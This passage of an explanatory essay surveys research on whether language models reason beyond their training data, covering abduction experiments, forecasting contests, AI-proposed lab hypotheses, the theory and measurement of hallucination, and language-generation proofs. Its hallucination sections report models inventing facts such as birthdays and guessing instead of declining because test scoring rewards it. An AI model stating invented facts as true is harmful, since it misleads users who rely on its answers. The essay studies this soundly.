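In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Sohaib Imran, Rob Lamb and Peter Atkinson tested whether a model can use a fact it learned in training to explain text in its prompt. They used three fictitious chatbots, two from an earlier study and one of their own. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers that described these habits but contained no sample replies. They then gave it a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked for its name and how it behaved.

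GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84 percent of the time after one or more German replies. The high starting rate makes the second figure less impressive, but the odds still rose from about even to a little over five to one, so the replies did count as evidence. The model mostly failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini did not show the ability at all.

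Imran and colleagues suggest two ways GPT-4o might have reached the right name. It might have inferred the habit from the replies and then recalled which chatbot had it, which would be an abduction followed by a deduction. Or training might have linked the name and the description so closely that German text brings up both. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written these replies could distinguish the two mechanisms, since a simple association gives no way to answer that question.

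In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds, with more vowel-initial words in each round. GPT-4o needed all seven rounds before half its words began with vowels, but only four if it had first learned the descriptions. The descriptions clearly helped, but it is less clear that the model was identifying itself as Axolotl, because it gave that name most often after the second round and less often as the behavior became stronger.

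All three hypotheses were in the training data, so at best GPT-4o chose among explanations that people had already written. The Pangolin result is modest evidence for the middle claim but no evidence for the strong one.

### Preferring simple hypotheses

When several hypotheses fit, people usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models do the same. They invented families of creatures with made-up names, hid some facts about them, and asked models for hypotheses to explain a list of observations.

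Their illustration uses real animals. Three hypotheses explain all the observations: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Explaining the observations uses each hypothesis three times. Another answer replaces the hypothesis about rodents with separate ones about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy, which already follows from the rest. It also explains everything, but takes five hypotheses with ten uses in total. Sun and Saparov score an answer as

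quality = average uses per hypothesis in the answer ÷ average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer

The longer answer scores (10 ÷ 5) ÷ (9 ÷ 3), or about 0.67. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

The simpler answer here, "all rodents are mammals", is also riskier because it makes a prediction about hamsters, which "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" do not. A model that avoids the general hypothesis is less ampliative than it could be.

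Models answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when one fact was missing from a small family. When several facts were missing and the family tree had an extra level, most models' accuracy fell below 50 percent. Their answers often explained the observations but weren't the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did better. In the smaller families, nearly all their answers explained every observation, but noticeably fewer were the simplest explanation. Some models fell back on repeating an observation as its own explanation, which accounts for that observation but no others. In a related result, *LLMs Can See the Smoke* (2026) reports that models often identified only some of the underlying changes when several interacted.

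These results don't necessarily contradict the bias toward simple functions that researchers have found in untrained networks. That bias is about which calculations a network tends to perform, and it doesn't imply that a trained model will prefer simple theories when someone asks for one. Further training on such problems helped a little, raising the accuracy of a small Qwen model by between 1.5 and 11 percentage points, depending on the size of the family.

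### Whether language models can jump

Some critics think no amount of practice will be enough. The title of Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) comes from Albert Einstein, who described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues by elimination that Einstein must have used abduction to reach general relativity.

Induction would not have been enough, because the observations gave almost no reason to give up Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and many astronomers blamed the oddity in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Deduction would not have been enough either, because the right premises were missing. The crucial one came to Einstein in 1907, when he realized that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. He later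 called this the happiest thought of his life. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists now call the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein got there by imagining physical sensations, which a system trained on text cannot do, and proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act.

Zahavy concedes that a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that one that searched the literature for contradictions might notice the one between Newton's physics and Maxwell's theory of light. Zahavy also says ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a hidden rule from a few colored grids, require an abductive leap. In December 2024, o3 solved over 75 percent of a set of such puzzles. If Zahavy is right about the puzzles, language models can already make small leaps, and the dispute is about whether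 larger leaps require a body or a simulated world.

The argument for that is weaker. Einstein said that words played no role in his thinking, but this is one physicist's account of how he worked, and there may be other ways. In one thought experiment, a closed box accelerates through empty space. If someone inside lets go of objects, they all appear to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Anyone can deduce this from Newton's laws without feeling anything. The leap is to treat the effect as real gravity, and Zahavy doesn't show that this step requires sensation. Zahavy's own examples of productive intuitions include Kepler's belief that the Sun must be at the center, which was closer to religion than to a physical feeling.

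The accuracy of Newton's theory is a good reason to doubt that a system trained only to predict planetary positions would arrive at relativity. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model trained on the work of both Newton and Maxwell could do so while trying to reconcile them. Humans discovered field equations even though evolution did not select for doing so.

Legg, in *Peirce and Generative AI*, draws on a different part of Peirce's philosophy, the theory of signs. A symbol gets its meaning from convention, as the word "city" does. An index has a real connection to its object, as a yellow sky does to a distant bushfire. An icon shares its object's structure, as a map does. Legg argues that language models have mastered only symbols. Without indices, nothing ties their statements to particular things in the world, which is why they make up answers. They also lack the structure of logic,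 because they lack icons. Legg cites a conversation in which ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies.

That example is from 2023, and models have since produced long proofs, which are hard to reconcile with a general inability to follow logic. Text also has some connection to the world. Weather causes weather reports, so a corpus of reports is indirectly connected to the weather. Legg's point about indices is stronger for hypotheses, because someone eventually has to compare a hypothesis with what it is about. But a model that receives readings from an instrument has an index in Peirce's sense. The argument therefore supports connecting models to measurements more than it shows that models cannot infer.

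Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models only appear to perform abduction. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then settle on the battery. A mechanic might say the same, but they hold that the mechanic reasons about the car, while the model continues the text in the way that people who explain such problems usually do. They also describe "over-abduction", a model's tendency to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

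This view is hard to test. Floridi and colleagues suggest that when models outperform people, the training data may have contained many similar problems. They take failure on an altered problem as a sign that the models never understood the original. If both explanations are always available, no result can count against the view. They accept that models can suggest hypotheses that people haven't considered, and want people to check them. That is compatible with the strong claim, which is about whether the hypotheses are new and correct rather than how a model arrives at them.

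### Forecasting events

No text written today entails what will happen next month, so every forecast of an uncertain event is ampliative. A language model also can't copy the answer, as it might in most other tests, because nobody has written it down yet.

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

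Metaculus compares forecasters on a logarithmic scale. If one team gave the actual outcome a probability of p and the other gave it q, the difference between them is

100 × ln(p / q)

A team leads by 20 points if it gives 61 percent to the outcome that occurred and the other team gives it 50 percent. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13 percent against 50 percent. The lead is 100 times the difference between the two teams' cross-entropy losses, so the contest scores predictions of future events with the same measure that training uses on old text.

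Besides drawing on their training corpus, the bots can search the news, where they may find betting odds or other people's forecasts. But neither a news summary nor the corpus entails the outcome, and the bots now weigh such evidence about as well as professionals. This strongly supports the middle claim. It gives weaker support to the strong claim, because a forecaster can often do well just by knowing how frequently similar events have happened.

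### Predicting unpublished experiments

Scientific experiments offer a similar test. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict results in psychology. Both models could reproduce patterns of cultural bias that researchers had already found in large collections of text. Neither successfully predicted new results absent from its training data.

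Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) got much better results with the same generation of models. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for experiments that had not been published and so could not have been in the training data. So Lehr and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold for experiments in general. Survey experiments may be unusually easy for a language model, because they measure how people react to a piece of text.

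*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) found a similar ability in a less verbal field. The researchers took summaries of recent studies and made a second version of each with a different result. Language models picked the real version 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for neuroscientists. Choosing between two results is easier than predicting one, and an altered summary may read a little less naturally. The studies had also already been published, although the researchers looked for signs that the models had memorized them and found none.

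Predicting which idea will work is closer to what scientists need. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from GPT-4.1 and a tool for searching earlier papers, and trained to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in tests. It was right 77 percent of the time on papers published after the model's training data ended, and 64 percent on unpublished ideas. Without this training, even strong models such as o3 did no better than chance. The system had therefore learned something about which ideas tend to succeed, but it didn't have to come up with the ideas.

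In a well-known case from 2025, Google's AI co-scientist proposed a hypothesis that biologists had already confirmed but not yet published. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how a certain type of mobile DNA gets into many different species of bacteria. They had found that it picks up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. When they put the question to the co-scientist, in which several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, this explanation was its top hypothesis.

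The answer was less new than it first seemed. New Scientist reported in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?* (2025) that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which already said that this DNA takes tails from viruses. The team had assumed that the DNA could only take them from viruses infecting the same cell. Penadés said that everything had already been published "but in different bits". Combining the published findings was still ampliative, because they didn't guarantee that the DNA could use tails from elsewhere. But the step was smaller than it would have been without the earlier paper.

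### Hypotheses confirmed in the laboratory

In other cases the experiment came after the AI's suggestion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this work back to Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam kept a list of competing hypotheses written in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. But people had defined the language in which Adam could state a hypothesis, and King says that inventing concepts the designers did not specify remains an unsolved challenge.

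Systems built on language models can propose a much wider range of hypotheses, but they usually depend on people for the laboratory work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, asked Google's system for existing drugs that might treat a form of leukemia. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and chose which to test, and several of the drugs inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, suggested treating a common cause of blindness by helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People chose the disease and did the experiments, while Robin proposed drugs and analyzed the results. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that ripasudil, an eye drug already used for glaucoma, had the intended effect on cells.

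In a third example, researchers at Google and Yale University trained a language model on gene activity in individual cells. They wanted a drug that would make tumors easier for the immune system to recognize, but only where a small amount of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and one of its picks was silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Google, 2025) describes how the researchers then tested the drug on human cells of a type absent from the model's training data. The drug increased the immune markers on the cells by about 50 percent when combined with a low dose of interferon, but had no effect on them alone. The researchers supplied the unusual question as well as the laboratory work.

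The experiments could have failed, so these are real successes for ampliative inference, though limited ones. Most promising results in cells never lead to a treatment, and published reports tend to feature the suggestions that worked. The silmitasertib prediction came without an explanation of why the drug works. Robin's proposal included a mechanism, which makes it a better example of abduction, but it was built from ideas biologists already had.

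Finding a new connection between known ideas can still be valuable. King recalls the work of Don Swanson, who noticed in 1986 that one group of papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, while another linked similar changes to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had connected fish oil to Raynaud's. Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help was a new hypothesis even though every part of it was in print, and a small clinical trial later supported it. Language models can look for such connections across far more papers than a person could read. On the definition used here, a correct hypothesis of this kind supports the part of the strong claim about explanations, if nobody had already proposed it, but not the part about new concepts.

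That proviso is hard to check. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about models deriving new science are not properly scientific, partly because outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a finding was already there. The objection is fair for many discoveries, since a literature search can easily miss an obscure thesis or a web page. It is weaker for forecasts and unpublished experiments.

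Current models also seem to be better at some parts of research than others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This fits Sun and Saparov's finding that models often stop at an explanation that works when a better one is available. But the tasks are a small sample of one organization's work, and the results show the models' usual performance rather than their best.

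### Models trained on the past

One way to meet Mossel's objection is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Its corpus then lacks later discoveries, and people already know which of the model's hypotheses are correct. In 2025, Daniel Göttlich and colleagues described a family of such models in their *History LLMs* project. Each model has 4 billion weights, and their training texts end in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946.

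According to the Free Press Journal article *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would test for human-level general intelligence by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

A corpus that ended in 1906 would test Zahavy's argument better than one that ran to the end of 1911. Einstein published the equivalence principle, which Zahavy considers the decisive leap, in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so the later corpus would already contain it. That corpus would also contain the mathematics of curved spaces. The model would still have to suppose that gravity *is* the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations, which took Einstein several years, including a long period spent on wrong ones.

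The test also needs a way to tell general relativity from a patched version of Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit is not enough, because astronomers had already measured the discrepancy and a model could adjust a formula to match it. The bending of starlight by the Sun is better. In the 1911 paper, Einstein used the equivalence principle alone to predict that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory gives about twice as much:

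1911: angle = 2GM / (c²R)

1915: angle = 4GM / (c²R)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. A model that only repeated what its corpus contained would give the smaller figure. If a model instead derived the larger figure from its own theory, it would have gone beyond everything in print, and astronomers' later measurements show that the larger figure is correct.

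A failure would be harder to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test too. A model might also fail because it had too little training data. Göttlich and colleagues trained their models on about 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what large models use today, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a much more capable one.

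A success would count only if the training data contained nothing from after 1911. Scanned books are often misdated, and later editions may add a modern introduction. The experimenters could also give away part of the answer in a prompt, for example by asking the model to describe gravity as geometry, which is one of the main ideas. Even without giving hints, they could influence the result by trying prompts until the right equations appeared, because they would be using their own knowledge of the equations to decide when to stop.

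## When going beyond the data produces errors

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. Many hallucinations are ampliative inferences from true premises to false conclusions, usually on very little evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

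### Copying, miscalculating and guessing

A model can also produce a falsehood without guessing.

| Error | Example | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Copied falsehood | A model repeats a web page's claim that the Earth is flat | False |
| Failed deduction | A model counts two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | True, and they settle the answer |
| Unsupported guess | A model makes up a stranger's birthday | True, but they leave the answer open |

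When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. One likely reason is that it receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Working step by step can correct a failed deduction like this one, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

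Researchers disagree about which of these errors to call hallucinations. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) apply the word only to plausible but false text of unclear origin, not to copied falsehoods or miscalculations. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general, including errors in counting letters.

Even a made-up birthday shows some successful induction. DeepSeek-V3 gave valid dates in the requested format, so it had learned what birthdays look like, but no rule would let it infer a person's birthday from their name.

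### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting text well can lead a model to invent facts. People often write about what somebody had for lunch, so a phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But a model that generates whole sentences with the same probabilities will describe lunches that nobody ate.

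The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which a learner can't work out from other facts. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary, since someone who knows a million of them still has to guess the next person's.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true. Of these, 20 million give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the corpus, and the other 80 million are about 5 million better-known people. A statement removed at random has a 20 percent chance of giving a birthday that the rest of the corpus lacks. The next statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so it has about the same chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. The estimate depends on the share of statements, not the share of people. Here, 80 percent of the people appear only once, but they account for 20 percent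 of the statements.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model generates each type of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. In the example, it must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has no information about which of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these birthdays will be false. As a result, about 20 percent of its statements will be false, even though every statement in its corpus was true.

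In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and N = 100 million, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 0.18. The 2023 formula is useless for birthdays, because at the same 99 percent certainty it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, or 300/364 = 0.82. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the new limit.

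The result doesn't cover facts that appear many times in the corpus, such as Einstein's birthday and the titles of most books and articles. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for models to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible reason why they do. The result doesn't cover sums either, because they follow rules and so are not arbitrary facts.

The result also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because, if the model gave too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, raising that probability would lower its loss. Later training can make the model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining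 but less so after reinforcement learning. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating their probability on well-learned facts, and this reduced hallucination.

### Rewards for guessing

Later training can reduce guessing, but models still guess a lot. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

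"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes stating a confidence level t in a test's instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95 percent sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should say "I don't know".

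AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, also penalizes wrong answers. When the test came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered partially. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

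A model could get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question, so the firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right, more than any other model, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22 percent wrong. On the questions it didn't get right, it was far more likely than Carbon to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

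These differences suggest that training can reduce guessing, but models from different companies also differ in many other ways, so successive models from one company make a better comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 to 51 percent while accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model must therefore have declined to answer more often when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, so those two figures aren't comparable with the 4 percent for Argon. They also don't show whether the way tests are scored contributed to the improvement.

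### Generating without identifying

A database can be free of errors, but it never goes beyond its data. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) asked whether a learner can keep producing new strings and eventually stop making errors.

In this setting, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. An adversary secretly picks one language from the list and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner never sees examples of strings outside the language or finds out whether its own outputs were right.

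Mark Gold showed in 1967 that in such a setting a learner often can't identify the language. Suppose the candidates are all the arithmetic progressions, some with a first number and some endless in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "every whole number from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "every whole number from −1 up", then does the same with −2, and so on. If the learner stops making these guesses, the adversary can continue upward forever, and the learner never reaches the right answer. If the learner doesn't stop, the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, positive and negative, while the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses.

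Producing new members of the language is much easier. A progression that contains 3 and 7 must also contain 11, 15 and 19. This follows deductively from the sample and the premise that the language is on the list.

Now suppose that each candidate is a progression with a first number, plus any finite set of stray numbers. The numbers 3 and 7 no longer entail 11, because both could be strays. For the same reason, no finite sample entails any new member. The learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding the gap between them to the larger one. Because there are only finitely many strays, the two largest numbers will eventually both come from the progression, and every later output will be correct. But each output is an ampliative inference, because the learner can never tell whether more strays will come.

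Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can do this for any list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on.

1. It takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a string the adversary has revealed.
2. It marks a remaining candidate as "critical" if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it. Each critical language therefore lies inside all the critical languages before it.
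3. It outputs a new string from the last critical language.

Suppose the true language is the even numbers, and the learner considers four candidates in this order: all positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4. The adversary has revealed 4 and 8, which rules out the multiples of 3 and leaves the other three candidates critical. The learner outputs 12, which is a multiple of 4 and therefore even. If the adversary then reveals 6, which rules out the multiples of 4, the learner starts choosing from the even numbers. A learner that used the first candidate to fit the sample would always use all positive whole numbers, because no even number contradicts that candidate, and could keep producing odd numbers.

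The method works because the true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Any candidate earlier in the list that doesn't contain the true language is missing at least one of that language's strings, which the adversary will eventually reveal. Once the adversary has revealed these strings and the learner has gone far enough down the list, the last critical language is either the true one or a subset of it.

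If the list is finite, the learner can avoid all errors after a fixed number of examples, but the theorem gives no such number for an infinite list. The theorem also assumes that the true language is on the list, and it shows what is possible in principle, not how transformers behave. Still, it shows that a learner can be right about new cases forever without identifying the rule behind them. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law did something similar in practice.

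### Validity and breadth

In the example with even numbers, the learner avoided errors by keeping to multiples of 4. In harder cases, it may restrict itself to smaller and smaller parts of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most lists of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can both stop making errors and remain able to produce every unseen string in the language. A model can do both for every countable list if it also receives examples of strings outside the language. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply such examples.

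Covering part of the language is easier. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the language's strings in a fixed order and measures what share of them the learner ever outputs. With the original method, the share can shrink to zero. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, recount a better method from their earlier work that always covers at least half. No method that outputs one string per turn can guarantee more, because even if the learner knew the language, the adversary could reveal about half the strings before the learner got to them. The share of one half counts everything the learner outputs over time, so it is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies when a model must be able to produce every unseen string at once.

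A learner that covers half the language can still leave large gaps, like a chatbot that writes well about most subjects but never about one of them. Kleinberg and Wei also measure the share covered within every large region of the language. For some lists of candidate languages, a learner that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee any positive share by this measure. If strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do when a model represents text as vectors, there may also be no method that is best whichever candidate is the true language.

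Allowing more errors doesn't always help. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the learner keep making errors forever at a rate below a set limit. This makes generation possible for some uncountable collections of languages. But they also construct a collection for which a learner can eventually stop making errors while covering a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of error lets it guarantee more.

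### What makes an answer more than a lucky guess

A model that makes up birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries. Few people would call a correct guess knowledge, because the model would have given the same date if the person had been born on another day. Its answer about Einstein depends on his actual birthday. If he had been born a day later, the corpus would have contained that date and the model would probably have learned it. Some philosophers use the word "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, but they disagree about what it is.

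According to one popular theory, a belief is warranted if it comes from a reliable process. But how reliable a model is depends on the questions it is asked. A model that gets 80 percent of birthdays right may be right about all the famous people and wrong about almost everyone else. Users have more reason to believe a model's answers if it declines when it doesn't know. Leaving aside partial answers, the AA-Omniscience figures imply that when they answer, Gemini 4 Carbon is right about 93 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76 percent, even though Fable answers more questions correctly overall.

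Nobody can inspect the reasons behind most of a large model's answers. The philosopher Laurence BonJour described a similar case in 1980. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. He comes to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. BonJour argued that the belief is unjustified, because Norman has no reason to trust it. Someone who uses a well-tested model has a record of how often it was right, which Norman lacks. That record supports the next answer only by induction, so Hume's problem applies, as it does equally when someone trusts a thermometer because of its past accuracy.

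In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn (2025) imagine AlphaPot, a system that learns to restore broken pottery by training on scans of damaged pots whose original shapes are known. After it does well on pots outside its training data, archaeologists give it one with important pieces missing. The question is whether its reconstruction is only a hypothesis about the missing pieces or can also serve as evidence of where the pot came from.

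Khosrowi and Finn compare AlphaPot with a climate simulation. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that a simulation can provide "higher-order evidence", which is evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. Khosrowi and Finn think AlphaPot's output is at least higher-order evidence. They tentatively suggest that its reconstruction could also be new "synthetic evidence" for people who can't make the same inference, because AlphaPot has to find the patterns in the style of Iberian pots itself, whereas scientists build known equations into a simulation.

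An obvious objection is that all the information was already in the scans. Khosrowi and Finn reply that, on some views, a pattern exists only once someone or something has picked it out. This reply depends on a disputed theory of patterns, and they may not need it, because archaeologists who can't extract the information from thousands of scans learn something from the reconstruction whether or not the pattern already existed.

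The objection matters more when archaeologists combine the reconstruction with other evidence. Suppose AlphaPot gives the broken pot a rim like those of pots from a certain town. If archaeologists cite both this rim and the pot's similarity to the town's pots as evidence that it was made there, they may be counting the same evidence twice. A newly excavated piece of the real rim would be independent evidence.

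AlphaPot's record is also weak evidence of how well it would judge pots from a culture missing from both its training and its tests. Inspecting how it reaches its answers would help. Nanda and colleagues could see from a network's weights why its method of adding modulo 113 works for sums it had never seen, whereas a test score only supports trust in cases similar to those tested. When we can neither read the mechanism nor find a relevant record, the answer itself has to be checked, as Lean checks formal proofs and laboratories have tested drugs that models proposed.

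## Popular pictures of language models, tested one by one

Most people who discuss language models picture them as something familiar, such as a phone keyboard, a parrot or a photocopier. Six such pictures are common, and they conflict with different claims.

| Picture of a language model | What it rules out, in its best version |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, or a stochastic parrot | That models mean or understand what they write |
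| A lossy copy of the web | The middle claim, and with it the strong one |
| A store of patterns that blends neighbors | The strong claim |
| An average of its authors | The strong claim |
| A cultural technology | The strong claim |
| A mind that reasons free of its data | That models depend on their corpus |

All six pictures are compatible with the weak claim, that models produce statements their corpus does not entail. Cruder versions of the first two contradict it, because they hold that a model can only repeat what it has read. A single birthday made up by a model is enough to refute those versions.

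### Autocomplete and the stochastic parrot

"Autocomplete" accurately describes how a base model writes, one token at a time. Writing this way doesn't limit what the finished text can contain, so the usual phrase "just autocomplete" is wrong to suggest that nothing impressive could come out of it. For any text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some possible next-token predictor would print it when given the title. The hard part is finding that predictor by training. "Autocomplete" also fits less well after reinforcement learning, which can favor answers that nobody would have been likely to write.

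*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the picture its best-known form. Most of the paper is about the costs and harms of ever larger models, such as the spread of stereotypes found in web text. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", using information about how they combine but not about what they mean. It argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and training text contains only the forms. People also write with an intention to communicate and some idea of what their readers know. A model has neither, so readers supply any coherence they find in its text.

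This is mainly a claim about meaning, and evidence about ampliative inference neither supports nor refutes it. Someone can accept that GPT-3.5 worked out that "City 50337" was Paris and still hold that the model meant nothing by "Paris".

Other parts of the description are testable. If models stitched sequences together haphazardly, they should do badly when no observed sequence contains the answer, yet a model identified the code-named city as Paris although no training example had linked the two. Bender and colleagues also deny that a model's text is grounded in any model of the world, and the evidence on this is mixed. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 represented the numbers as points on a circle, a correct model of its small world, whereas the transformer that predicted orbits had no usable law of gravity.

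The parrot picture is still a good warning about fluency, because a model can state an invented birthday as fluently as a real one. Bender and colleagues point out that people are quick to read meaning and intent into fluent text, whatever produced it.

### A blurry copy of the web

In 2013, workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan. The three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy labeled all three 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as one. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) uses this incident to explain hallucinations. Suppose someone had to store all the text on the web in 1 percent of the space it needs. A program could keep only statistical regularities and later rebuild approximate text from them. It would replace lost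 details with something plausible, as the copier did.

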